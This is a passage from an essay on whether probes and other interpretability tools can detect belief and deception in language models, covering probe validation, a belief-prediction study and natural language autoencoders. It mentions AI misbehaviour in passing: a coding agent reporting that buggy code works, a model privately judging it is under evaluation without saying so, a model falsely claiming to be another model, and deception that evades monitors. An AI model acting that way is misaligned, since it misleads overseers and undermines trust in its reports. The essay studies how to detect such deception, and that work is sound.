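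The information test is easier to pass than it sounds. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warned that it is unclear what we can infer from a probe's success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialized networks. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for chance. A sensible precaution is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well there, its success is little evidence of what the trained network has learned.

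The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that earlier truth probes generalized poorly, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless it affects what the system does in an appropriate way. As Williams and colleagues recount, Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded with better datasets and with interventions to show that the directions they found influenced the model's answers. An intervention can still be ambiguous, because if a dataset's false statements are also less familiar, changing a direction may alter how the model represents familiarity as well as truth. Harding similarly argues that one existing method, which repeatedly removes whatever directions a probe can use, can't distinguish the proposed content from a confounding alternative.

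The possibility of misrepresentation matters most for detecting lies. Suppose a model believes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. A probe for the model's beliefs should label this claim "true". Someone who checked the probe against an encyclopedia would count that as an error. But if the probe gave "false", we would wrongly accuse the model of lying when it repeated the myth. A probe that was always right about the world would therefore be a poor guide to the beliefs of a model that was sometimes wrong. When the probe and the encyclopedia disagree, we have to work out whether the probe or the model has made the mistake.

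*Representation in large language models* leaves this condition out. Harding included it because she thinks representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. According to the later paper, neither explains anything on its own. Whichever view of representation is right, a lie detector needs the condition because it has to distinguish lies from mistakes.

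Even a probe that met all three conditions might not detect belief. Williams and colleagues report David Chalmers's point that a system that represents a proposition can have different attitudes to it. Believing that the house is on fire, for example, is very different from intending to set it on fire. Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to find out which attitudes a system has, and to which propositions. In the White House example, Gemini presumably had to represent the claim that the documents were secure to write its answer, whether or not it believed the claim.

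Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They think that the better a representation meets these criteria, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief. This seems reasonable, but it makes labelling examples even harder, because the right label may sometimes be "partly".

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

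We can also study belief without looking inside a model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same uncertain fact.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Each case had one uncertain fact: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. The model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely the fact was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out.

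Some prompts described equivalent decisions in different ways. One offered a bet that gained two points if the player was the werewolf and lost one if not. If the probability that the player is the werewolf is *p*, the expected gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. Another told the model to act if the probability was above one third, and another made missing a werewolf twice as bad as a false accusation. A model with a settled belief should make the same choice each time, unless it dislikes betting or responds to some other difference between the prompts.

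Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief by a number *z* between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

log odds of yes = α + β × log(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. For example, if β is 3 and α is the logarithm of 8, the odds of taking the bet are 8 × (*z* / (1 − *z*))³. A model with *z* at one half would take it 89% of the time, one with *z* at one third would take it half the time, and one with *z* at one fifth would take it 11% of the time.

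After fitting these rules on some cases, they inferred *z* for a new case from some of the model's answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions usually put answers in the right order, with scores between 0.8 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance. The predictions also explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers. Less capable models were much less predictable, and their decisions often changed when the same problem was presented as a bet. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate in a domain not used to fit the rules.

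The simplicity of the rules matters because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, one number could encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough. Alignment maps found an algorithm in untrained networks for the same reason. Here, allowing more flexible rules or a second number made no detectable improvement, which is good evidence that a single degree of belief is a useful description of how these models answer.

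This predictability doesn't show that the models were sincere. A model that consistently answered all 16 prompts as if it held some other belief would be just as predictable, and *z* would then measure the belief it was pretending to have. In Werewolf, the model always answered as a player who wasn't the werewolf, so its role never called for lying. The direction of *z* also comes from the model's answers, because Smolin and Wilder tie its scale to the reported probability.

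Another of their experiments supports the worry that beliefs change with context. They had two models reason about each case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the answer. A belief we infer from one conversation may therefore not be the model's belief in another.

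The study does not identify an internal vehicle for *z*. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires any particular internal state. In principle, one number per case could perfectly predict the output of a giant table of stored answers, although a probe of the table's storage would find no common pattern. Smith and colleagues give a more realistic example. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, although it has no component for recognizing them and finds each one by a separate search. Deception might work similarly in some networks. The word "deception" would then describe their behaviour well, but a probe might have nothing consistent to detect.

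### Turning activations into text

Anthropic now has tools that describe activations in ordinary language. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. He reports that translating internal activity into text is proving feasible and that such tools are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

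*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. One copy of the model under study turns an activation into text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the text revealed cases where the model "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated.

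The training doesn't reward the text for being true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that we can't directly check an explanation's accuracy, because we don't know what thoughts an activation encodes. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the two copies could in theory share a code. If one wrote "real" wherever it should have written "test", and the other read "real" as "test", the reconstruction would be just as good. This is the same relabelling as before, with English words in place of 0 and 1. Both copies begin as ordinary language models, which makes such a code less likely but doesn't rule it out.

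So it matters that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings by other methods, including changing the prompts. A reconstruction meets something like Harding's information condition, but we need interventions to show that the model uses the information.

Another tool, the J-lens, lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that is better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly because it filters spurious words from the list. Such a filter can make the output easier to read, but it needs validation because it might remove a word that matters.

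### What a detector would be detecting

Suppose a probe becomes active as the coding agent reports that its program works, and we want to say that the agent believes there is a bug. Whether that belief could be a fact about the agent, and how we would check, depends partly on one's view of content.

On the semantic view, content helps determine what a system computes, so it must be more than a convenient description. On this view, if the agent's states have the right kind of content, there is a fact for the probe to detect. The view alone doesn't establish that language models have beliefs, but if they do, the labels that Smith and colleagues want exist, although we don't know them. To validate the probe, we would gather independent evidence about what the agent believed in many cases and count how often the probe was wrong. If content depends on the agent's surroundings, we would also have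 to repeat this in each new setting, because the same activations might represent a real website in one setting and a simulated one in another. A probe that reads only activations couldn't distinguish the two cases.

On Egan's view, the theory would describe what makes the probe's direction active and how that affects the agent's report. "The agent believes there is a bug" would be a gloss, and so might "the agent expects the reviewer to reject this". As with the frog, there may be no further fact that makes one of them correct. A high score on labelled examples would show that the probe's output matches the labels people chose. Validation would mean testing the causal claims, then checking whether the gloss helps us predict and prevent what worries us.

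This need not make a detector arbitrary. We could tell the agent that the reviewer accepts programs with bugs and see whether the direction stays active. If it does, the gloss about bugs fits better than the one about rejection, and Egan could accept this result because it concerns causes. Smith and colleagues, whose view is close to hers here, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system will do. They accept that this may leave some details unsettled. If I say I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. They still think strategic deception is identifiable in principle, which seems right, since we can often tell that someone is lying without settling every detail of what they believe.

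We can use Piccinini's account to identify which computation the agent performs, but we need a separate theory of content to determine whether one of its states represents a bug. Validation then has two parts. We could first show that later layers respond to the probe's direction, and how, without mentioning bugs. We would then need the theory of content to justify calling the direction a belief. The causal results would still hold if that theory turned out to be wrong. It would help to report the two parts separately. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside a network and for what it represents. We may have good evidence from activations that "the deception feature was inactive" without having good evidence that the model wasn't deceiving anyone.

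Piccinini's distinction between miscomputing and misrepresenting is useful here too. An agent that deceives a reviewer may not be malfunctioning, because its computation may be running as training shaped it. A monitor that checks only for departures from the agent's usual algorithm could miss the deception.

These views would differ most clearly in practice if two detectors did equally well on every case we could label but disagreed about a new one, such as Gemini's claim to be Qwen. If there is a fact about what Gemini believed, at most one detector is right, and we should look for evidence to decide between them. Egan could accept both as useful for different purposes, provided that neither misidentified the causes. On Piccinini's account, knowing everything about the computation might not be enough to choose between them. A developer deciding whether to release the model would have to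 act before the matter was settled, and would do better to look at each detector's predictions about what the model would do next.
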